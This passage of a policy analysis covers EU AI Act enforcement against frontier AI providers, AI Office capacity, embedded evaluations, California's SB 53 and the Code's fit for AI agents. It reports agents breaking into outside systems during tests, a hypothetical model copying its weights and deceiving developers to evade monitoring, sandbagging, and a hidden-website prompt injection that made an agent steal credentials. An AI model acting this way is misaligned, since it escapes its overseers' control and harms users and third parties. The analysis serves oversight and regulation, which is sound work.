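A signatory should already have covered most of this in its Framework and Model Reports. The AI Office may have found those documents too general, or wanted answers that carry a penalty if they are misleading. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to answer. None of the published accounts mentions a question about the criteria for acceptable risk, where the Code gives companies the most freedom.

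### Does signing keep the AI Office away?

The AI Office has promised to focus on whether signatories follow the Code, so signing mainly changes what the Office asks. Signatories can still receive formal questions. In October, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, among the recipients, along with some Chinese companies she did not identify. InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026) reports her remarks from an interview with European Newsroom.

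Cooperation may count for more than signing the Code. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider had received the request, because the Commission had already been talking closely with some of them for months. According to Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, the AI Office was also expected to start with problems common to all providers, such as safety and security. A signatory that answers questions early may therefore get fewer formal ones, at least until a problem arises.

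### From questions to a formal case

On 31 July, two days before the powers started, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking incidents involving the companies' models, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described these incidents in October as the first test of the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, identifies them as the break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent its requests after deciding that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen listed the same subjects as in August (security, external evaluation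 and monitoring), so these may well have been the August requests rather than a second round.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their house in order, and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

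Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the AI Office is preparing the first formal cases under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, against OpenAI and Anthropic (cited in Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Office could open them that month, though the decision may slip into January. Neither company has commented publicly.

Such a case would have to address the dispute over models used only inside a company, since the incidents happened during testing. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts question how far the AI Office's powers extend. She adds that Google has disclosed a similar incident, in which a Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

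The AI Office has ways around the problem. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that OpenAI's flagship model Sol also took part in the break-in, and the Act clearly covers Sol if OpenAI had placed it on the EU market. The Commission declined to say which of the models involved were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen. Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks from a model's development, which includes testing. The companies could still object that the incidents happened in July, before the Commission had its powers.

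### Does the AI Office have enough people?

The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to Stan. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. The figures of 36 and over 40 may come from different dates or ways of counting. Most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

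This rough estimate of what 40 people can do uses assumed figures throughout. If each person works 220 days a year, the unit has 8,800 working days. If it receives 60 Model Reports a year and three people spend ten days on each, reading them takes 1,800 days. Testing one model thoroughly might take five people 20 days for each of the four specified risks, or 400 working days, so testing ten models would take 4,000. That would leave about 3,000 days for dialogues, incident reports, formal requests and other work. If the number of reports tripled, reading them and testing the same ten models would take 9,400 days, more than the unit has.

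The AI Office can probably read everything it currently receives, but it can test only a few models itself. Virkkunen said in the October interview that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly difficult to evaluate, and that doing so required highly qualified people and enough time.

Critics have long wanted the AI Office to have more staff. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the present safety unit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone.

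The AI Office has outside help. In August it announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, with model testing among his subjects. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts had recently met for the first time. According to the Commission, the AI Office has also invited bids for technical assistance, including safety testing of AI agents. These experts can add skill, but the AI Office still needs its own staff to decide which models to test and what to do about the results.

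It has also opened three channels for tips:

- The **Complaint Tool** lets people and companies report providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises.
- The **Whistleblower Tool** lets people who work with providers report possible violations securely.
- A **channel for downstream companies** lets businesses that build on a general-purpose model report its provider.

The second is likely to matter most for systemic risk. A customer can notice that a model misbehaves, but only someone inside the company is likely to know that a manager left a bad test result out of the Model Report. A few tips from insiders could save a small unit a lot of searching.

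### Is enforcement too slow?

Shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups urged it to use them "with confidence and resolve", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. The article also reported growing criticism of the EU's digital rules from the Trump administration. This criticism may make the Commission more careful about acting against American companies.

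The Commission's pace is not unusual by its own standards. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law's duties for the largest platforms started in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X within months, though none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic this winter, it will have taken about as long as it did with X.

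Models change faster than platforms, so the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, before the AI Office had opened any case about the summer's incidents. By the time a case ends, the model it concerns may be several generations old. The AI Office can still change how a company tests its next model, which is a good reason to prefer binding commitments to a fine years later.

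Some of the criticism this autumn went beyond the AI Office. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Soares that current safeguards against AI threats were "entirely inadequate". On 1 December, Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, called for concrete measures instead of more studies and ministerial statements (Bede, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*).

### Putting outsiders inside the companies

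All the checks so far depend heavily on what companies choose to write down. The AI Office is considering embedded evaluations, and Hungary has proposed sending a team of EU experts into the companies.

| | Model Report | Embedded evaluation | Hungary's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model | The provider, usually with some outside testing | Independent evaluators with employee-like access | A team of EU experts |
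| When | Before release and at updates | Over an extended period | From development and testing onwards |
| Power over the model | None, but the AI Office can act on the report | None mentioned | Could slow or stop development |

The AI Office's November call for its workshop on embedded evaluations suggests things that evaluators might see, including internal-only models, training data, monitoring systems, incident records and logs of how a company uses its models. They might also get advance notice of new training methods.

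Suppose a company runs 300 hacking tests, and in two of them the model tries to reach the internet but a firewall stops it. The five random samples in the Model Report would have only about a 3% chance of including either run. The provider decides whether the two runs matter enough to include anyway. An embedded evaluator could search all 300 logs, ask the engineers who knew about the attempts, and check whether anyone tightened the firewall afterwards. An internal-only model might have no Model Report.

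How much the public or the AI Office would learn from embedded evaluations depends on what evaluators may publish. The European Commission asks whether they should be free to publish what access a company refused, and whether a redacted report should state that the missing material affects its conclusions. Such a statement seems particularly useful, because readers could then tell a harmless redaction from one that hides the main finding. For now, the AI Office is only collecting proposals, and the Code doesn't expressly require embedded evaluations.

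Hungary's idea comes from an informal discussion paper it published in October. According to Bede, the Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) would join a company while it was still developing and testing a model, and carry out its own risk assessments. If it judged a model too risky, it could intervene. Tanács noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also recently called for independent experts in development and testing, but argued that voluntary commitments by companies were not enough.

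FAST could reveal a danger months before the first Model Report. For instance, a team present during OpenAI's July tests might have questioned whether the test environment was really cut off from the internet. Such a team could also see whether a company postponed a safety test to meet its launch date, which a finished report might not show.

The EU would probably need a new law to stop a model's development, because Article 93 refers to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model on the market, not to halting a training run. Most of the leading companies also train their models outside the EU, where EU officials have no right of entry. The EU could make access a condition of selling in its market, but a company might then delay its release there or withhold its most capable models from that market.

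Staffing would also be a problem, since five experts at each of ten companies would make 50 people, more than the AI Office's whole safety unit. The presence of officials could also make it less clear who is responsible. If a FAST team watched a company prepare a model and raised no objection, the company could later argue that the EU had accepted the risk. If embedded evaluators had no veto, the provider would still make the decision and be responsible for it.

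## How far does the same work satisfy California's SB 53?

OpenAI and Anthropic, which may soon face the first formal EU cases, are both based in San Francisco, and California has its own law on many of the same risks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall only on large developers, which are those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law concerns catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of these things:

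- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety.

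### The two sets of rules side by side

The last column gives the duties of a large developer.

| | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Models above 10^26 operations |
| Risks covered | Four specified risks, plus any others the provider identifies | Catastrophic risk, as defined above |
| Framework | State of the art, with criteria for acceptable risk | Describes the developer's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds |
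| Assessment before release | Full assessment; no release unless the risks are acceptable | Whatever the developer's own framework provides for |
| Internal use | Covers internal versions of released models; disputed for models never released | Summary of any catastrophic risk assessment, normally every three months |
| Outside evaluators | Compulsory for each risk, with two exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it involved them |
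| What the regulator receives | Unredacted Framework and Model Reports, and incident reports | Internal-use summaries and incident reports |
| What the public receives | Summaries, where necessary | The framework and a report on each new model, with redactions |
| Incident deadlines | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
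| Penalties | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |

The biggest difference is that SB 53 does not require the remaining risk to be acceptable before a model is released. It requires a developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before release, and then to do what it described. A company could comply by writing that its chief executive weighs the risks against the benefits, and then having the chief executive do so.

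Seth and Sankarapu argue that SB 53 "kept the claims and dropped the teeth" of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required outside safety determinations. They are right that SB 53 dropped the outside checks, but wrong that it dropped civil penalties. Its penalties are small, though. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of that revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%.

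### Do the same risk assessments count?

An assessment of biological weapons or loss of control will largely work for both the Code and SB 53. A cyber assessment written for California may be too narrow for the EU, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directs the model step by step while attacking a hospital, the attack seems to fall outside that part of the definition. The Code's definition of cyber offence risk includes the risk that a model makes such gangs more effective.

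The damage threshold excludes more. Suppose AI helps criminals carry out 2,000 ransomware attacks that cost €600,000 each, or €1.2 billion in total. No single incident comes near the $1 billion threshold, so a developer could leave this risk out under SB 53, although a provider would have to consider it under the Code.

The safest approach is therefore to do the EU assessment first and take the California summary from it. The company still has to check that the assessment covers the risks in California's definition, such as a model committing extortion on its own.

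### One release under both regimes

In this invented example, a company with $20 billion in revenue has signed the Code. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and its staff start using an early version in January 2027. As in the earlier example, it notifies the Commission on 2 February and releases the model on 1 June, this time in both the EU and California.

| Date in 2027 | EU | California |
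|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Last day to give the AI Office the Framework | The company should already have published its framework |
| 31 March | Nothing due | Summary of any internal-use risk assessment, on a quarterly schedule |
| 1 June | Full assessment finished; Model Report or interim report sent | Public report on the model |
| 22 June | Last day for a delayed Model Report | Nothing due |
| 30 June | Nothing due | Next internal-use summary |
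| 1 December | Six-monthly update of the Model Report | No equivalent |

SB 53 requires the company to publish its report by the time it releases the model, even if it uses the EU's extra 15 business days. The public could therefore read a summary of the test results on 1 June, three weeks before the AI Office receives the detailed version.

Suppose the company discovers on 1 September that the model has copied its own weights to an outside server, and nobody has been hurt. It must send the AI Office an initial report by 6 September. In California, unauthorised access to the weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. But SB 53 also requires a report if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If the model copied its weights out this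 way, the company must report the incident in California by 16 September.

This second rule covers some events that the Code does not. If the company had caught the model before it copied anything, the Code would have treated the event as a near miss and required no incident report. California could still require one, because the deception is reportable even if it causes no harm.

### What can the company reuse?

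The company could base most of its paperwork on one set of documents:

- **Framework.** The thresholds, safeguards, security measures and governance rules can serve both regimes. For California, the company must add how it uses national and international standards and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. For the EU, it must add its justification for the acceptance criteria, forecasts of when it will reach the next tier, and the trigger points for quick tests.
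- **Report on the model.** A system card can double as California's public report. It needs summaries of the risk assessments and their results, as well as practical details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A Model Report for the AI Office needs far more, including test samples and the full case for release.
- **Incident reports.** One form can collect the facts for both regulators. California also asks whether the incident involved internal use.

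METR's template shows what a combined framework might look like. The November 2025 version marks which passages come from the Code and which from SB 53. It mostly uses one set of deadlines for reporting incidents to both regulators, and adds California's 24-hour rule. For damage above $1 billion, the deadline is two days, although California allows 15. A single set of deadlines is simpler for staff in an emergency, but the company would promise more than either law requires. METR does not believe that its template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

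Some duties in each text have no real counterpart in the other. The Code requires outside evaluation before release and free access for some researchers afterwards, while SB 53 requires neither. SB 53 requires a large developer to let employees who work on serious safety risks report concerns anonymously inside the company, with monthly updates on the investigation. The Code does not require such a channel and lists active reporting channels only as one sign of a healthy risk culture.

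The quarterly summaries of internal use are probably California's most useful addition. They go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and can cover a model that the company never releases, for which the AI Office might receive no Model Report. But METR notes that SB 53 doesn't specify which risks the company must assess. METR's template suggests reporting how many staff can use each non-public model, who has access to versions without safeguards, and how much the models speed up the company's own research. A company could send a summary that leaves all of this out. Under the template, the company would also send these reports to the AI Office, which would help with one of the largest uncertainties in the EU rules.

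### Harmful manipulation

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't list manipulation. It would cover a model that ran a fraud on its own and stole more than $1 billion, because it includes theft by false pretense, but not a model that covertly changed the result of a referendum, because a changed vote is neither an injury nor property damage. A framework that covers only California's risks therefore omits manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory to the Code must assess.

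Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework seems to have had this gap at first. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported on 19 December that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53. In its announcement, Anthropic listed cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control, but not harmful manipulation. It described the document as its framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements".

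By 23 July 2026, ten days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation to its description of the same framework. Anthropic gave no reason, but the Code is the obvious explanation, because it names this risk and SB 53 doesn't. The description is evidence that the framework covers manipulation, but it doesn't show how well Anthropic tests for it.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also serves both regimes. It has no tiers for manipulation, which seems to fall short of the Code but should not be a problem under SB 53.

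### Does California require more publication?

For the models it covers, SB 53 requires more publication than the Code does. The Code leaves signatories room to argue that a summary isn't necessary, but SB 53 always requires a large developer to publish its framework, and to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time of release. SB 53 has no exemption for models that resemble a safe older one, so a company that didn't have to publish anything about such a model under the Code could still have to publish a report under California law. The company must put the report on its website, where Europeans can read it too.

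California is also stricter than the Code about redactions. The developer can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must keep the original text for five years. The Code permits similar removals from public summaries without requiring an explanation.

The published report can still contain little detail, because SB 53 requires only summaries of the assessments and their results. A company could write that it tested for biological weapons risk and found the risk low, without giving a score. The Code's public summary can be just as brief, but the AI Office also receives the Model Report, and California's authorities get no equivalent.

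Anthropic publishes more than SB 53 seems to require. It releases system cards with new model families and, every three to six months, risk reports that discuss whether development and release should continue. OpenAI's public summary of its Framework can also be enough for California if it covers all ten required topics.

### Does complying with one law count under the other?

Complying with one law doesn't automatically satisfy the other. The duties in SB 53 apply in addition to those under other laws, so following the Code doesn't remove any of them. California's Office of Emergency Services can recognise other incident-reporting rules only if they are federal and at least as strict as SB 53's, so an incident report to EU authorities can't replace one to the California office.

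The EU rules are slightly more flexible. Under the European Commission's text, signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the Code's provisions, but a state law isn't an international standard. A company that hasn't signed the Code could include its California framework in its evidence of alternative means of compliance, but it would still have to fill the gaps, including manipulation. A signatory can also send the AI Office its Model Report as a public link, so both regulators can use the same document if it contains everything the Code requires.

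The regulators can't easily rely on each other for information either. SB 53 lets California's authorities pass incident reports to the federal government and state bodies but doesn't mention foreign regulators, so the AI Office would probably have to ask the company.

### When a public promise goes further than the law

A large developer violates SB 53 if it fails to comply with its published framework, so the promises it makes there are enforceable. Suppose a company's framework promises outside testing of every new frontier model, and the company then skips it for a new model that is no riskier than its predecessor. The Code allows this for similarly safe models, but California could fine the company up to $1 million, even though SB 53 does not itself require outside testing.

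The promise also applies in the EU if the company included it in the Framework it gave the AI Office, because the Code requires signatories to implement the processes in their Framework. If the promise appears only in the California document, skipping the test doesn't breach the Code, though the AI Office could reasonably ask why the two documents differ.

California's penalty applies to the published framework, so a strict promise in a confidential EU Framework has less effect there. But the company must not make materially false public statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, so it couldn't advertise a strict limit on releases while following a looser one.

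SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so it is unclear whether California could fine Anthropic for breaking a promise about election manipulation in its combined framework. The AI Office could still object if the promise were also part of Anthropic's Framework under the Code.

Anthropic argues that SB 53 prevents companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments. This is largely true of the published framework, because a company that weakens it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The argument is less convincing for the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic keeps separate as a voluntary policy. Breaking that policy wouldn't necessarily violate SB 53, although falsely claiming to follow it could.

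Fines for broken promises also give companies a reason to promise less. A developer could write "we use outside testers where appropriate" instead of "outsiders test every model", and California would have little to enforce. A signatory that uses the same framework in the EU has less room to be vague, because the Code requires it to set measurable risk tiers and explain how it uses them.

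## How can the Code keep up with better evaluation methods?

Some of the Code's requirements become stricter when testing methods improve, even if nobody changes the text. Others change only if the AI Office issues guidance or organises a revision, or if a harmonised standard replaces the Code. The table compares these routes using the earlier example of a university that publishes a better test for sandbagging in March 2027.

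| Route | What has to happen | When signatories might have to use the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Rising state of the art | Researchers publish the test | Spring 2027, but nobody announces a date |
| Guidance | The AI Office explains what it expects | Whenever the AI Office is ready; the Commission's study of Commitment 8 came 15 months after the Code |
| Formal revision | Drafters change the text, the Commission assesses it and companies sign it | Around March 2028, if a review starts in July 2027 and drafting again takes eight months |
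| Harmonised standard | The Commission requests a standard and standards bodies write it | No date, because there is no request yet |

### Changes that need no new text

The Code requires evaluations to be at least state of the art, so a provider testing a new model in late 2027 would need to use the new sandbagging test or something equally good. Better evaluation methods are also a reason to update a Model Report, so the test could reveal a problem in a model that passed its full assessment a year earlier.

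The Code has no procedure for deciding when a test becomes state of the art. It doesn't specify whether one convincing paper is enough or whether other teams must first get the same results.

A new test can also come out shortly before a planned release. If the test came out on 10 May 2027 and a provider planned to release a model on 1 June, only 16 business days would remain, fewer than the 20 that the Code gives as an example of appropriate evaluation time. The provider could delay the release, rush the new test, or rely on the old test and run the new one after the release. The last option seems reasonable if the old test was still the best available in April, but the provider can't be sure that the AI Office will agree.

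### Guidance and the Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office could settle such questions in guidance, which the European Commission mentions as a way to clarify concepts in the Code. Signatories have already agreed to follow such guidance, so they wouldn't have to sign anything new.

The AI Office also discusses the Code with companies in the Signatory Taskforce. Membership is optional, but most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. The third meeting covered forecasting future capabilities and identifying scenarios for harmful manipulation (CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*). The Code requires both but mostly does not specify how to do them.

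At the Signatory Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office showed how providers can assess systemic risk by analysing how people use a model after release. The group also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow a company to consider proceeding with a model because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

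The AI Office therefore seems willing to accept clauses like OpenAI's within narrow limits, although Measure 4.2 makes no exception for them.

Only signatories can join the taskforce, which leaves out independent researchers and civil society groups. They were also absent from the provider workshops during drafting, but this time they can read short summaries of the taskforce's meetings.

### Who can start a revision?

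Article 56(8) of the AI Act requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation" of codes as appropriate, particularly in light of emerging standards. The article gives nobody else a right to demand a review. The European Commission lists three possible reasons for a formal update: technological developments, changes in the risk landscape, and experience with applying the Act.

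The European Commission has promised that the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. Counting from publication, the first review is due by 10 July 2027, though it doesn't have to produce a new text. There is no public sign that the review has begun. In September 2026, the Commission's website still offered the original text and mentioned no revision.

A revised Code would not automatically bind existing signatories. The Commission will invite them to sign the new text, and they may decline or withdraw from the Code altogether. The Commission has not explained what would happen to a company that stayed with the old version. Under the amended Article 56, it must regularly monitor whether codes achieve their objectives, so it could presumably conclude that the old text no longer covers the duties in Article 55. The company would then need another way to demonstrate compliance,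 as Meta does now.

*The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an academic commentary, describes the AI Office as central to drafting, reviewing and adapting the Code. Because the Office also supervises the companies, it can use what it learns from enforcement to revise the Code, but it needs those companies to sign the new version.

### Why is a harmonised standard still far off?

The Commission can request standards for the duties of general-purpose model providers as well as for high-risk AI systems, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* shows. But according to the European Commission, the current work covers only high-risk systems. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying standards for general-purpose models because it wants to test the Code first. The delay seems sensible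 while experts still disagree about what good risk modelling looks like.

The work on high-risk systems suggests that a standard would take years. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021. In October 2025, they adopted exceptional measures to finish key standards by the end of 2026, including a small drafting group for the six most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). A standard on quality management became applicable on 14 October 2026 (according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*), more than five years after the committee was set up.

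Part of the difficulty is that the experts are used to choosing their own topics and pace. *Generative AI and international standardization* (2025) explains that companies usually propose a standard when they see value in it, whereas a harmonised standard starts with a list of items and a deadline from the Commission. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, standards for general-purpose models are expected in "August 2027 or later". Without a request from the Commission, a date after August 2027 looks much more likely.

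A standard would give providers more certainty than the Code because it carries a presumption of conformity, but it could also let them rely on outdated tests. If a 2030 standard prescribed the 2027 sandbagging test and a far better test appeared in 2031, a provider could keep using the old one and still be presumed to conform. Lawmakers expect standards bodies to update standards as the state of the art changes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, but the Commission must review a new version before it can carry the presumption.

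Corporate influence is also disputed in standard-setting. The complainant in a European Ombudsman case had asked the Commission in January 2025 about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on the AI committee.

### Do the 2025 rules fit AI agents?

AI agents are models that use tools to pursue complex goals over many steps with little human supervision. They existed when the drafters wrote the Code but have since become mainstream, so they are a good test of whether the Code can handle new developments without being revised.

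In *Regulating AI Agents* (March 2026), Kathrin Gardhouse, Amin Oueslati and Noam Kolt argue that the AI Act makes three assumptions that agents undermine:

- regulators can tell where a system begins and ends when a company deploys it;
- its risks stay fairly stable afterwards;
- each company in the chain has a clearly defined role.

One of their examples is an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. Over a month, it lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked for them. It also offered to deliver products in person. A later version, with better models and a second AI agent as its "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at *The Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A provider that had tested it only in Anthropic's offices would have greatly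 overestimated how well it worked.

Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the Act but consider the Code "comparatively comprehensive and adaptive" on unreliable behaviour by agents. The four specified risks cover many of their concerns, including agents that escape human oversight and deliberate misuse such as disinformation campaigns. The Code's list of risk sources also includes learning after release and collusion with other AI systems.

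They find that the Code works less well where the danger comes from a long series of actions or from the setting in which a customer uses the agent. For example, attackers hid instructions on a website that made Google's Antigravity agent steal a user's credentials and code. A test of the underlying model could easily miss this if it didn't include web browsing. The table lists four such problems and possible solutions.

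| Problem | What the Code already requires | What might solve it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent adopts a harmful strategy gradually during a long task | State-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended ones | Longer tests, without a new text |
| Filters judge single requests, but an attack can consist of many harmless-looking steps | Safeguards that hold up against deliberate attacks | Monitoring of whole series of actions; guidance could describe how |
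| Compulsory external evaluations happen only at intervals | Free access for some outside evaluators after release | A revision, if continuous outside checks are to be compulsory |
| The customer chooses the agent's tools, permissions and setting | Tests that match the expected use | A change to the Act for new duties on customers |

The second problem could arise if an attacker asked an agent to list the devices on a network, check which ones had old software, write a script for one of them and copy some files. A system administrator might routinely make each of these requests, so a filter that checks them one at a time may let them all through. Checking the whole series together gives a filter a much better chance of detecting a break-in.

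The criticism of external evaluations is partly right. The Code doesn't rely only on occasional checks, because outside evaluators with free access can test a model continuously. But they can't see what other customers' agents are doing. The provider can more easily spot misuse that takes weeks, so the AI Office's July presentation on analysing use after release matters for agents.

The last problem is the hardest to solve through the Code, because the Code binds only companies that develop models. Businesses that deploy agents have fairly light duties under the Act, and revising the Code wouldn't change those duties.

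Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the EU's AI Act Advisory Forum, which includes business and civil society representatives, met on 16 November and discussed AI agents as a possible topic for its advice.

### Is it better to revise the text or let the standard rise?

A rising standard can include a new test within weeks, without reopening the rest of the Code to lobbying. But nobody knows exactly when the new test becomes compulsory. This favours less careful companies, because a cautious provider may run every promising new test while a competitor waits until the AI Office complains.

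A revision gives every signatory the same text on the same date, but it is slow, and companies could again threaten not to sign. During the original drafting, the public disclosure requirements became weaker in every version, so people who want stricter rules can't assume a revision would produce them.

Companies have objected to both vague and detailed rules. Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty is an argument against a standard that rises as evaluation methods improve, but in papers on the drafts, industry also opposed precise duties that would have made compliance easier to predict.

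Many researchers and campaigners are currently more concerned with enforcing the Code than with revising it. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, its demands include full enforcement of the existing Code and the capacity to verify what companies report about their computing power and test results, but not a revision of the Code. This order of priorities makes sense, because a stricter text would achieve little if the AI Office couldn't check whether companies followed it.

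Two EU advisory bodies, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, published the Ethics Advice Mechanism's joint statement *The next phase of artificial intelligence* on 16 November 2026. It recommends that regulation evolve with the technology without compromising existing legislation, and calls for stronger testing of highly autonomous AI and for learning from near misses. Testing could become stronger under the current Code as the state of the art advances, but the Code would probably need a revision before providers had to report near misses separately.

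The AI Office could make the rising standard more predictable by publishing a dated list of the evaluation methods it considers state of the art and giving companies a few months to adopt each addition. The Scientific Panel could advise on the list. The panel discussed its first work on evaluations and on all four specified risks on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

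With such a list, providers might stop looking for better methods or train their models to pass the listed tests. The AI Office would therefore have to treat the list as a minimum and keep the test questions secret. It would also need staff to keep the list current, or providers could cite an outdated entry to defend a weak test.
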